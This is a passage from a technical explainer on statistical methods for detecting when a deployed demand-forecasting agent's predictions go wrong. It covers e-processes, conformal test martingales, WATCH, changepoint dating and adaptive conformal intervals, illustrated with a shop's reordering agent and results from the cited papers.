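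The third kind of change was local, affecting only some combinations of inputs at first and then spreading in steps. PITMonitor took 1,919 forecasts on average to detect it, more than three-quarters of the data after the change, while ADWIN took 115. The reordering agent's failure would be local if its forecasts went wrong only in promotion weeks. If one week in ten had a promotion, nine in ten PITs would look the same as before.

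The shop could give half of the starting dollar to a separate monitor that bets only on promotion weeks. That half has to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold to reach $100, which takes four or five more promotion weeks if the forecasts' miss rate in those weeks has risen from 10% to 30%. This works only if the shop can guess in advance where the forecasts may fail.

PITMonitor can also miss a change that comes after a long calm period, because its bets then reflect thousands of old outcomes and adjust slowly. PITs from after the change also join the comparison group, so each new one looks less unusual. Farran suggests using fewer bins or clearing the counts from time to time.

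### The running loss

A shop may care more about whether the agent is losing more money than about whether the PITs have changed. In 2021, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a monitor that tracks a deployed model's average loss and raises an alarm only if that loss exceeds its earlier level by more than a set tolerance.

This also works as a bet. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0, and the shop accepts a miss rate of up to 12%. The bettor multiplies her money each week by

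1 + 2 × (loss − 0.12)

which is 2.76 after a miss and 0.76 after a hit. If the miss rate is 12% or lower, her average multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. If the rate is 30%, she needs about 41 forecasts to reach $100. The same formula works for losses in dollars if the shop can name a maximum weekly loss and rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't need to know how the losses are distributed.

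The shop also has to estimate the earlier level, and as with CUSUM, an estimate that is too low can cause false alarms. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas accounts for this uncertainty, but doing so requires a separate set of past outcomes and slows detection.

### The rank of the newest error

An agent can calculate a conformal p-value without a full forecast distribution or a known miss rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the p-value is the share of errors, including the newest, that are at least as large as the newest. The two largest of the ten past errors used earlier to set the tolerance were 16 and 20. If the next error is 14, three of the eleven errors (14, 16 and 20) are at least that large, so the p-value is 3/11, or 0.27. If the next error is 25, it is the largest, so the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09.

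With ten past errors, the p-value can't fall below 0.09 even if the forecast is off by 1,000 units. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 past errors.

A conformal test martingale combines the p-values by betting on them. If the outcomes are exchangeable, the p-values (with ties broken at random) are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One bet on small p-values multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 minus the p-value. An error of 25, which has a p-value of 0.09, multiplies it by 1.41, while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. No multiplier exceeds 1.5, so even a run of record errors takes at least 12 forecasts to turn $1 into $100. A bolder bet would get there sooner after a large change but would lose more on ordinary outcomes.

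Standard conformal test martingales start betting at the first forecast, so they lose money during a long calm period, as the bettor did above. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can make their detection delay grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their version restarts at every possible date and spreads its money over a range of bets, because nobody knows in advance which bet will suit the change. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no detector with the same limit on false alarms can do better in the long run. In a simulation where the mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came at the latest time they tested.

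Ranks can't reveal a change that comes very early, because the few outcomes from before the change soon make up a negligible share of the data. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a version of this limit, which is why their theory covers only changes that come after a growing number of old outcomes. A newly launched agent should therefore compare its errors with those from pre-launch testing.

### WATCH

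A standard conformal test martingale raises an alarm for any lasting departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. The WATCH method of Prinster and colleagues is designed to adapt to mild covariate shift and raise an alarm only if adapting fails.

It does this by reweighting past errors. Suppose promotions again go from one week in ten to every other week. Each past promotion week then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other past week gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Suppose one of the ten past weeks had a promotion and produced the error of 20, and a new promotion week now produces an error of 18. The unweighted p-value is 2/11, or 0.18, which looks somewhat unusual. With weights, the old and new promotion weeks count for 5 each and the other nine weeks for 5 in total. The p-value is then 10/15, or 0.67, so the error is ordinary for a promotion week.

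These weights are unknown in practice, so WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and derives the weights from the classifier's predictions. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs, determines when the reweighting starts.

The second monitor also helps to diagnose an alarm. If both monitors have reacted, WATCH attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too large to adapt to. If only the main monitor has reacted, WATCH attributes the alarm to concept shift. This rule can mislead when both kinds of shift happen together. If a rival opened in the same month that the shop changed its promotions, WATCH would attribute the alarm to the promotions alone.

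Prinster and colleagues tested the reweighting on records from MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. After a harmless covariate shift, coverage stayed at or above its 90% target. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted to the shift and raised none. In a test where some images were brightened, WATCH raised no alarm when 40% of the images were clean and the rest were moderately brightened, but it did when only 30% were clean and the rest were severely brightened.

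They also compared WATCH with the loss-based test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on concept shifts. In the upper half of the table, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the lower half, the average run length is at least 20,000.

| False-alarm guarantee | Data | WATCH, delay in forecasts | Loss-based test, delay in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% ever | MEPS | 115.8 | 536.6 |
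| | Bike Sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 |
| | Superconduct | 173.2 | 802.9 |
| Run length of 20,000 | MEPS | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| | Bike Sharing | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| | Superconduct | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast as the loss-based test under the stricter guarantee, but the two are nearly equal on MEPS and Bike Sharing when false alarms are allowed at long intervals. A shop that can tolerate an occasional false alarm therefore gives up little detection speed by tracking the loss, which is closer to what it cares about. The loss-based test needs more computation, which grows with the square of the number of forecasts.

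The main theorem in the first four versions of the WATCH paper wrongly claimed that the weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and they now give a counterexample with three observations in which the third p-value depends on the second. Multiplying bets is only safe if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones. If the p-values are dependent, a bettor could exploit the pattern and get rich even if the forecasts' quality hasn't changed.

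The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Demand would violate this condition if customers who stocked up last week bought less this week, because the order of the weeks would then matter. The correction doesn't affect the experiments, because the condition holds automatically for the kind of covariate shift that WATCH tests for.

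### Dating the change

To decide which sales records it can still use, the shop needs to know when the trouble started, and an alarm in week 60 doesn't give that date. PITMonitor gives a single best estimate of it. In Farran's simulations, the estimate was off by 1.2 forecasts on average after an abrupt change and 6.8 after a gradual one. After the local change it was off by 1,839, because the monitor tended to pick the last and strongest step instead of the first.

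*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a range of dates with a guaranteed chance of containing the date of the change. The method tests every possible date in two directions. If the change came in week 40, the data from week 40 to the alarm all come from the new regime and should be exchangeable. Data from week 30 onward mix both regimes, which is evidence that week 30 is too early. The method also tests backward from each date to find dates that are too late, such as week 50, because the data before week 50 also mix both regimes. The range consists of the dates that neither test rejects.

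The guarantee applies only if the alarm came after a real change. Saha and Ramdas showed in earlier work that no method can drop this condition if the detector has a finite average run length, because after a false alarm there is no change date to find. The method also has to rerun the detector on simulated data to estimate how often it would reach each date without raising an alarm if nothing had changed.

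In one test, a stream of images switched from handwritten threes to sevens at image 400, and the method's 90% range for the switch point was 395 to 400. When each part contained 20% of the other digit, the range was 396 to 407. In another test, wine data switched from white to red at bottle 400. The method gave 90% confidence that the first 386 bottles were white, so a winery could release those and inspect the rest.

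Suppose the reordering agent's alarm comes in week 60 and the estimated range for when the change happened is weeks 38 to 45. The shop can treat weeks 1 to 37 as the old regime and weeks 46 to 60 as the new one. It already has 15 outcomes from the new regime, more than the nine that conformal prediction needs for a finite 90% interval, so it may not have to wait two months before the agent can resume.

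### Inflation and mortgage forecasts

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied e-processes to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They went through the historical data month by month, fitting nine forecasting models to the data up to each date and then betting that the PITs of the new forecasts were not evenly spread.

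The Bayesian vector autoregression models were overconfident. For the United States, the evidence against them rose sharply during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, reaching between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ depending on the version and the forecast horizon. For forecasts one month ahead, an ordinary test on the whole sample found nothing wrong. The euro-area results show how such a test can miss a year or two of bad forecasts among more than a decade of good ones. The PITs of another model, a dynamic factor model, looked fine over the full period, and the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.815. The e-process stayed near 1 for most of that period, then began to climb in late 2022 and reached about 10⁷.

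An e-process can also fall while forecasts are still bad. In the 1990s, the dynamic factor model's one-month forecasts for the United States were too wide, and the evidence against them rose to about 10⁴. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow, but the bets were still that they were too wide, so the bets lost and the evidence shrank. An agent that took the fall as a sign of recovery would have resumed too early. Grob and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of recent PITs next to the e-process.

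*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and the model's predictions are too low for almost everyone. The shop has the same problem if a heat wave raises demand for every drink by 20%. The shop can correct this by raising all the forecasts, but it needs a new model if the old one no longer predicts which drinks sell best.

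Xu separates the two cases with two monitors. The first takes the month's total as given. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers pay early, it tests whether those 300 had high scores from the model. The second tests whether 300 is close enough to the predicted total. On Freddie Mac loans from January 2016 onward, the second monitor raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The first monitor stayed below its threshold for both models, which suggests that the predicted totals needed correcting but the models could be kept.

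Xu also used a more sensitive rule that looks for any change in how strongly outcomes follow the scores. It signaled a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018 and a strengthening for the retrained one in August 2019. The theory behind this rule guarantees an average of only 20 months between false alarms, but in simulations without a change, only about 2% to 4% of runs had a false alarm over the same 116 months. In an earlier period, the rule's alarm for the retrained model came in the month of the first retraining. A monitor can detect the agent's own updates as well as changes in the world, so the shop should record when it retrains the model.

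These methods can also prevent overreaction to changes on a dashboard. Lenders often track AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who pays early above a random one who doesn't. Xu simulated months in which the link between scores and outcomes stayed fixed. The simulations reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC after 2016 (95% interval, 48% to 100%). Much of the variation in AUC could therefore have occurred without any change in that link.

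### Forecasts several steps ahead

All of these bets require each outcome to arrive before the next bet. When orders take four weeks to arrive, the shop makes four forecasts before it can score the first. If a single cold spell makes all four miss, multiplying their e-values counts the cold spell four times.

Grob and colleagues handle this by splitting the forecasts into separate sequences. A four-week horizon gives four sequences. The first contains weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second contains weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on. Within each sequence, every outcome is known before the next forecast, so multiplying is safe. The test averages the highest value each sequence has reached. Because the sequences can depend on each other, the threshold must be multiplied by e × ln(h), where h is the horizon and e is about 2.718. This factor is 3.8 for four weeks and 6.8 for twelve months.

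Suppose the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% and the shop wants at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With forecasts one week ahead, detection takes about 30 weeks. With forecasts four weeks ahead, the average of the four sequences has to reach about 377 instead of 100. If they grow at the same pace, each needs about 39 outcomes. Each gets only one outcome every four weeks, so detection takes about 154 weeks. The wait can be shorter if one sequence happens to grow faster, but it will still be far longer than 30 weeks.

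Grob and colleagues saw this loss of power in their data. For one simple US model, an ordinary test rejected calibration at longer horizons with p-values between 0.001 and 0.005, while the e-process produced less and less evidence. The most overconfident models failed so badly in the crises that even the weaker e-process detected the failure. The shop could also have its agent forecast one week ahead every Monday, even though it orders four weeks ahead. Monitoring those forecasts would reveal a sudden fall in demand much sooner, but wouldn't test whether the four-week intervals are wide enough.

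### Certain but harmless changes

With enough data, a test will detect changes that are too small to matter. Valentin considers a forecaster that is right about the average outcome but slightly wrong about the spread. If the true spread is 3% larger than forecast, about 2,100 outcomes are typically enough to reject the forecasts at the 5% level. If it is 0.1% larger, it typically takes about 1.9 million. A retailer with 10,000 products collects that many in less than four years.

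Suppose this retailer's miss rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. After four weeks it has 40,000 outcomes, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing a difference this large when nothing has changed is less than one in 1,000. Yet the change causes only one extra miss in every 200 forecasts, and taking the orders away from the agent would probably cost more than those misses. PITMonitor can even raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, because it tests for any change in the PITs.

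Valentin recommends setting a tolerance in advance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points of coverage, and testing whether the forecasts miss their target coverage by more than that. He also recommends ignoring intervals that are too wide when only overconfidence is dangerous, as it is for a robot near a cliff. The shop has less reason to ignore them, because an agent that stocks to the top of an overly wide interval pays $1 a week for each unsold unit.

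A tolerance delays detection much more for small failures than for large ones. If the shop tests against a miss rate of 12% instead of 10%, detecting a rise to 30% takes about 40 forecasts instead of 30, and detecting a rise to 15% takes about 1,150 instead of 380.

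## Prediction intervals that widen after errors

The monitors described so far leave the agent's intervals alone until they raise an alarm. An agent can instead adjust its intervals after every outcome, widening them after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this, which works with any forecasting model and assumes nothing about how the data change:

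α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, which is 0.1 for the reordering agent, and err_t is 1 if forecast t missed and 0 if it hit. The agent uses α_t in place of α when it sets its margin from past errors, so an α_t of 0.05 gives the margin that covers 95% of them. The step size γ controls how much α_t changes after each forecast. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which means nine hits cancel one miss.

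Suppose demand changes so much that the agent misses every week. If α_t starts at 0.1, it falls to 0.001 after 22 misses and −0.0035 after 23. A negative α_t means a coverage target above 100%, which no finite margin can guarantee, so the interval becomes infinite after 23 weeks, or more than five months. If the agent sets its margin from a long record of normally distributed errors from before the change, the margin grows from 20 units to 23 after ten misses, 31 after twenty and 40 after 22.

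The agent adapts sooner if new errors replace old ones in its record. Suppose it keeps the last 100 errors, and every new error is larger than all the old ones. The margin then reaches the size of the new errors after seven misses. It would take ten misses if α_t stayed at 0.1, so most of the improvement comes from updating the record. With a very short record, the interval can widen too quickly. If the record holds only ten past errors and the agent uses the finite-sample rule from earlier, three misses in a row make the interval infinite.

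### What the long-run guarantee allows

An infinite interval can't miss, so α_t can't fall more than one step below zero. For a similar reason, it can't rise more than one step above 1. Gibbs and Candès use these limits to prove that after T forecasts, the overall miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

For the reordering agent, this bound is 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts it is 18.1 percentage points, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 28.1%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one point of the target takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 350 years of weekly orders.

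Most of this range covers intervals that are too wide. The same algebra gives a tighter limit on excess misses. Each miss beyond the expected 10% lowers α_t by 0.005 overall, and α_t can fall by at most 0.105, so there can be at most 21 excess misses. That makes the miss rate at most 12.1% after 1,000 forecasts. However, the agent may have to give infinite intervals to stay within this limit, and these don't help in deciding how much to order.

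The guarantee also doesn't cover when the misses happen. Suppose the agent misses 77 of its first 977 forecasts, slightly fewer than expected, and then misses 23 in a row. Its miss rate over the 1,000 forecasts is exactly 10% and α_t is back at 0.1, so checking either number at that point wouldn't reveal the shop's 23 bad weeks. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream.

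Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks. They refitted the forecasting model every day on the previous 1,250 trading days and tracked coverage over 500-day windows. For four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α fell far short of 90% coverage. The adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% for all 12. But a cluster of misses can be hard to see in a 500-day window, since 23 in a row lower its coverage by only about 4 percentage points.

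A larger step size shortens these clusters. With γ = 0.05, the guarantee after 1,000 forecasts tightens from 18.1 points to 1.9. But three misses in a row are then enough to make the interval infinite, even with a long record, and a working forecaster that misses 10% of the time will occasionally miss three in a row by chance. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how quickly the environment changes, which the shop doesn't know in advance.

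### How adaptation can hide a failure

Suppose the model keeps forecasting 100 after the rival opens and demand halves to 50. Its errors are now around 50 units, and covering 90% of them takes a margin of about 66. The interval from 34 to 166 has the right coverage, but an agent that stocks to the top of it sells 50 units, has 116 left over and makes $84 a week. With the old margin of 20, it would have made $130, so restoring coverage has reduced its profit further.

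The agent can avoid this by recording whether demand was above or below the forecast, as well as the size of each error, because it needs the direction to correct the bias. Nearly all the new errors lie between −70 and −30, so the corrected interval runs from 30 to 70. An agent that stocks 70 units makes $180, as much as it would with a correct forecast and 20 spare units.

Adaptation can also remove the evidence a monitor needs. Suppose demand becomes more variable, and the miss rate of the old intervals rises from 10% to 15%. With a long record of old errors, α_t has to fall to about 0.06 to bring the miss rate back to 10%, which takes about eight excess misses. A CUSUM designed for this change needs about 38 excess misses on average to raise an alarm, so it will probably never raise one if it counts misses of the adapted intervals. The shop should therefore run its monitor on the original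 20-unit tolerance, or on a measure that doesn't depend on α_t, such as the ranks used by conformal test martingales.

The adapted interval can still serve as a warning. The gap between 0.1 and α_t, divided by 0.005, is the number of misses beyond those expected since the agent started. If the agent's past errors are a good guide to current conditions, α_t has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so a fall to 0.05 would be unusual. The shop could hand ordering to a buyer if α_t falls that far.

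A limit on the width itself is closer to what the shop cares about. If the shop can tolerate at most 40 unsold units a week, it can stop the agent whenever the top of the interval is more than 40 units above the forecast. This limit would also catch an agent that has become very uncertain without missing often, but it would not catch a confidently wrong one until enough misses had widened the interval. The width limit therefore works best alongside a monitor of the original forecasts.

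### Faster recovery

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adapts the margin directly, using a standard method from control engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of the correction:

next margin = predicted margin + η(err_t − α) + r(total excess misses)

In the simplest version, the predicted margin equals the current margin and r is zero. With a step η of 2 units, each miss widens the margin by 1.8 units and each hit narrows it by 0.2. The margin can therefore grow beyond every past error without jumping to infinity, but going from 20 to 66 units takes 26 misses in a row. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) explains that in practice the step is proportional to the range of recent errors, so the margin grows faster when the errors grow.

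The integral part, r, adds a correction based on all the misses so far, and this correction grows steeply if the excess becomes large. The derivative part uses a second model to predict how large the next error will be. It could widen the shop's intervals before Christmas if the forecasts are always worse then, but it can't anticipate an event with no precedent, such as a new rival opening. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) leaves this part out because its forecasting model can itself learn from incoming data.

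Retraining the forecasting model creates another problem, because the recorded errors come from older versions of it. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recalculate all the errors whenever a new outcome arrives. For each past week, they work out what the current model would have predicted if it had learned from all the other weeks.

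Suppose the shop's model forecasts the average demand of the last ten weeks, and demand drops from a steady 100 to a steady 50. After five weeks at the new level, the forecast is 75. The agent's errors in those five weeks were 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30. Using the largest as the margin gives an interval from 25 to 125. Recalculating each week's error against the average of the other nine weeks gives about 28 for every week, old or new. The method of Jun and Ohn then gives an interval from about 44 to 106, which still contains 50 but is 39% narrower.

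They tested the method on simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 observations. The table compares the method with a version that uses the same forecasting model but leaves the old errors unchanged. Both versions update α_t by the rule of Gibbs and Candès. The figures are averages over 50 runs with a target coverage of 90%.

| Simulated data | Errors | Coverage | Average width |
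|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Recalculated | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| | Kept as they were | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Nonlinear | Recalculated | 90.3% | 2.13 |
| | Kept as they were | 93.7% | 2.63 |

Recalculating made the intervals 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the nonlinear one. Keeping the old errors gave more coverage than necessary on average, even though coverage near the target was hard to maintain after the change. The large errors from the transition probably kept the intervals wide after the model had learned the new relation.

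Jun and Ohn also tried four other rules for updating α_t, including ones that combine several step sizes. In the linear case, the average width across all five rules ranged from 2.72 to 3.04 with recalculated errors and from 3.76 to 4.16 with old errors, so recalculating the errors mattered more than the choice of rule. In tests on crime rates, electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, coverage stayed nearly constant with recalculated errors, but dropped sharply and recovered gradually with old errors.

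The method needs a forecasting model whose errors can be recalculated with a formula, without retraining. Jun and Ohn use kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similar past cases. Most other models would need retraining once for every past week in the record whenever a new outcome arrives. The shop also has to choose how many weeks to keep. In Jun and Ohn's tests, keeping too many made the intervals too wide, and keeping too few moved coverage off target.

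### When outcomes arrive late

Gibbs and Candès's rule needs each outcome before the next update, and they left late outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that forecasting several steps ahead splits the rule into separate sequences, each with its own α_t, much as Grob and colleagues split their e-processes. If the shop forecasts four weeks ahead, there are four sequences, and each needs 23 misses to reach an infinite interval. The agent can therefore miss 92 weeks in a row before all four intervals are infinite.

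The long-run guarantee weakens by the same factor. With a four-week horizon, the bound becomes 724/T, or 72 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, and the limit on excess misses rises from 21 to 84.

El Halabi and Brandt simulated forecast errors that shifted abruptly for 800 steps and then returned to normal. They measured recovery time from when coverage over the last 100 forecasts first fell below 89% to when it returned to at least 89%. The table gives recovery times in steps for records of the last 250 and last 100 errors.

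| Change in the errors | Record | Delay of 1 | Delay of 5 | Delay of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | 250 | 99 | 151 | 178 |
| | 100 | 79 | 128 | 128 |
| Mean shifts by 4 standard deviations | 250 | 102 | 131 | 114 |
| | 100 | 112 | 117 | 111 |
| Spread doubles | 250 | 136 | 162 | 223 |
| | 100 | 103 | 207 | 220 |
| Spread grows eightfold | 250 | 132 | 165 | 143 |
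| | 100 | 103 | 166 | 175 |

A cluster of misses stays in a 100-forecast average for 100 steps, so a recovery time just above 100 can mean that the intervals themselves recovered quickly. This also helps explain why longer delays didn't always lengthen the recovery, although they generally made the drop in coverage deeper. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that step size also contributed, because they chose it separately for each delay and the longest delays got larger steps. They chose these step sizes using the simulation results, so an agent that has to choose in advance would probably do worse.

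Recovery was usually faster with the shorter record when the mean shifted (in 24 of 28 comparisons), because it discarded old errors sooner. When the spread changed, the longer record was usually faster (in 27 of 35). El Halabi and Brandt attribute the longer record's advantage partly to the smaller step sizes chosen for the shorter one.

The two kinds of change also affect interval width differently, and so how long the agent stays stopped under a rule that halts it when its interval is too wide. After a shift in the mean, the intervals widened sharply and then narrowed as the agent learned the new level, so the agent could resume. After an increase in spread, they stayed wide for as long as the spread remained high. If demand becomes permanently more variable, the shop has to raise the width limit or leave the ordering to a buyer.

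Late outcomes can also make adaptation pointless if the errors depend on conditions that pass quickly. Suppose a warm spell makes the forecasts too low for about two weeks, but the shop learns each outcome four weeks later. By the time the agent widens its intervals, the warm spell is over. In simulations where each error resembled the one before, El Halabi and Brandt found that large steps worked best when errors stayed similar for longer than the delay, and small steps generally worked best when they didn't. This comparison was less informative for errors that switched between regimes.

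Adapting unnecessarily makes the intervals modestly worse. When the errors were independent and nothing changed, raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 made a score that combines interval width with penalties for misses about 7% worse, regardless of the delay.

### Adjusting caution directly from losses

An interval widens after any miss, even one that made no difference to the agent's decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the agent's behavior from its losses instead. A control variable λ sets how boldly the agent acts, and after each decision the agent updates it by

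λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t)

where each loss lies between 0 and 1, ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. A loss above ε makes the agent more cautious, and a loss below ε makes it bolder. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the α_t used to set the interval, this is the rule of Gibbs and Candès.

Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average loss over the first t decisions is at most

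ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

once t reaches K. The proof requires that a safe setting, λ_safe, exists. If the agent stays at or below this setting for K decisions, its average loss over them must be no more than ε, whatever happens in the world. For prediction intervals, a safe setting always exists, because an infinite interval can't miss. For actions, somebody has to establish that there is one.

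Suppose λ is the share of its usual order that the shop's agent may place, and a week counts as a loss of 1 if newly delivered goods go unsold. At λ = 0 the agent orders nothing, but if deliveries take four weeks, orders already on their way can still cause four losses. To keep the average loss at or below 10%, K has to be 40 weeks. If the agent starts at λ = 1 with a step size of 0.05, its average loss after t weeks is at most 0.1 + 60/t, or 20% after 600 weeks.

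If the shop also counts customers who leave empty-handed, ordering nothing is no longer safe, and the guarantee may not apply. A human buyer could be the safe setting, but only if the buyer's losses stay within the limit under any conditions. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the theory to robots and assumes that prediction errors have an upper limit, for example because everything nearby has a limited speed. Demand for umbrellas has no obvious upper limit.

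Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians recorded on video. The robot adjusted its caution to keep an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With three of the four step sizes tested, it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. The robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 meters of a person even in the successful runs, because the method guarantees only the average distance.

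A robot that used adaptive conformal intervals took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every step size tested. It widened its intervals after wrong predictions about people who were nowhere near its path. When the intervals became infinite, it stopped, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The pedestrians came from a single video recording and couldn't step around a stationary robot, so the collision results may not carry over to a real crowd. But the test shows that stopping isn't automatically safe.

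In a simulated factory, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt whose speed it could adjust. Over 1,000 runs, the method kept the average share of failed grasps within the 5% limit and did about as well as a controller given the right speed in advance. An algorithm designed to maximize successful grasps picked up more items but exceeded the limit.

The third test shows a weakness of controlling losses alone. A simulated trading agent bought a stock when its whole prediction interval was above zero, bet against it when the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise did nothing. Losses from its losing trades were limited to 25% a year. When its predictions were slightly informative, it earned high returns and stayed within the limit. When they were slightly misleading, it kept trading until its losses nearly reached the limit. Adaptive conformal intervals made the agent trade more cautiously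 and kept its losses well below the limit, but they also reduced its gains when the predictions were good.

A loss controller therefore limits the damage from bad forecasts without showing whether the forecasts are good. It allows the agent to take more risk whenever losses are below the limit, even if the agent would do better not to act. The shop would still need a separate test of the forecasts to decide whether to take the agent out of service.

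### Changes the agent causes itself

Real pedestrians would have reacted to the robot, and their reactions would have changed the data it learned from. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies this problem with simulated vehicles that avoid each other. A vehicle measures the errors in its predictions of the others' movements and adds a safety margin based on those errors. The new margin changes how it drives, the others respond, and the measured errors no longer reflect how well it predicts their movements.

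Their solution is for the vehicle to drive with its current margin, collect new data, recalculate the margin and repeat until the margin stops changing. They prove that the margin settles if each change leads to a smaller change in the next round. For example, if widening the margin by one meter makes the next calculation add half a meter, the later additions are a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total approaches two meters. If each addition were 1.2 times the one before, the margin would keep growing.

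Only one vehicle used a safety margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test. The table compares calculating the margin once with calculating it repeatedly, using the same total amount of data. Success means the vehicle reached its goal in time and no collision occurred.

| Vehicles and allowed miss rate | Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
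| Two, 15% | Calculated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | Calculated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the margin calculated once was far too cautious, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, the same method missed four times as often as allowed. Because the error can go either way, the agent can't correct for its own influence by always adding a little extra margin. Repeating the calculation brought the miss rate much closer to the limit, and retraining the prediction model each time gave the highest success rates. Without retraining, the margins for three vehicles began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so a margin that has stopped changing may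 change again later.

The shop could get into a similar loop. Wider intervals make the agent order more, the manager discounts the surplus, and the discounts make sales harder to predict, which widens the intervals again. An agent that resumes after a handback may also use the wrong margin. If it collected the nine outcomes it needs for a finite 90% interval while a human buyer placed the orders, its errors reflect the buyer's stock levels and discounts. The margin may be wrong once the agent's own orders start to affect sales. The shop can reduce this risk by returning a few products to the agent first and recalculating the margin from their results before returning the rest.

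## Warning signs available before outcomes arrive

When deliveries take four weeks, a monitor that waits for outcomes can't stop the orders the agent places in the meantime. But the agent has the price, the season and the promotion calendar when it makes each forecast. A monitor can compare these inputs with the training inputs, check whether several models give the same forecast, or estimate how accurate the forecasts are likely to be.

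### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect a change in the images that a classifier receives. Their best test runs old and new images through the classifier, which turns each image into ten probabilities, one per class. For each class, the test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. In the shop's case, if 30% of past prices and 55% of recent prices are below $10, the gap at $10 is 25 percentage points. The test converts the ten gaps to p-values and raises an alarm if the smallest is below 0.05/10, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

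They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, on two datasets of small images. The table shows the share of shifts the test detected.

| Strength of shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A shop with one product takes 20 weeks to collect 20 sets of inputs, while a retailer with 1,000 products collects 1,000 sets in a week. But the retailer's sets are equivalent to far fewer independent ones if every product follows the same promotion calendar. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlated data as an open problem.

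The test also detects harmless changes. It found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the p-value for that difference was about 3 in 10 billion, yet the classifier read the sixes in both sets well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that tests on individual inputs can be too sensitive because they don't account for the model's performance.

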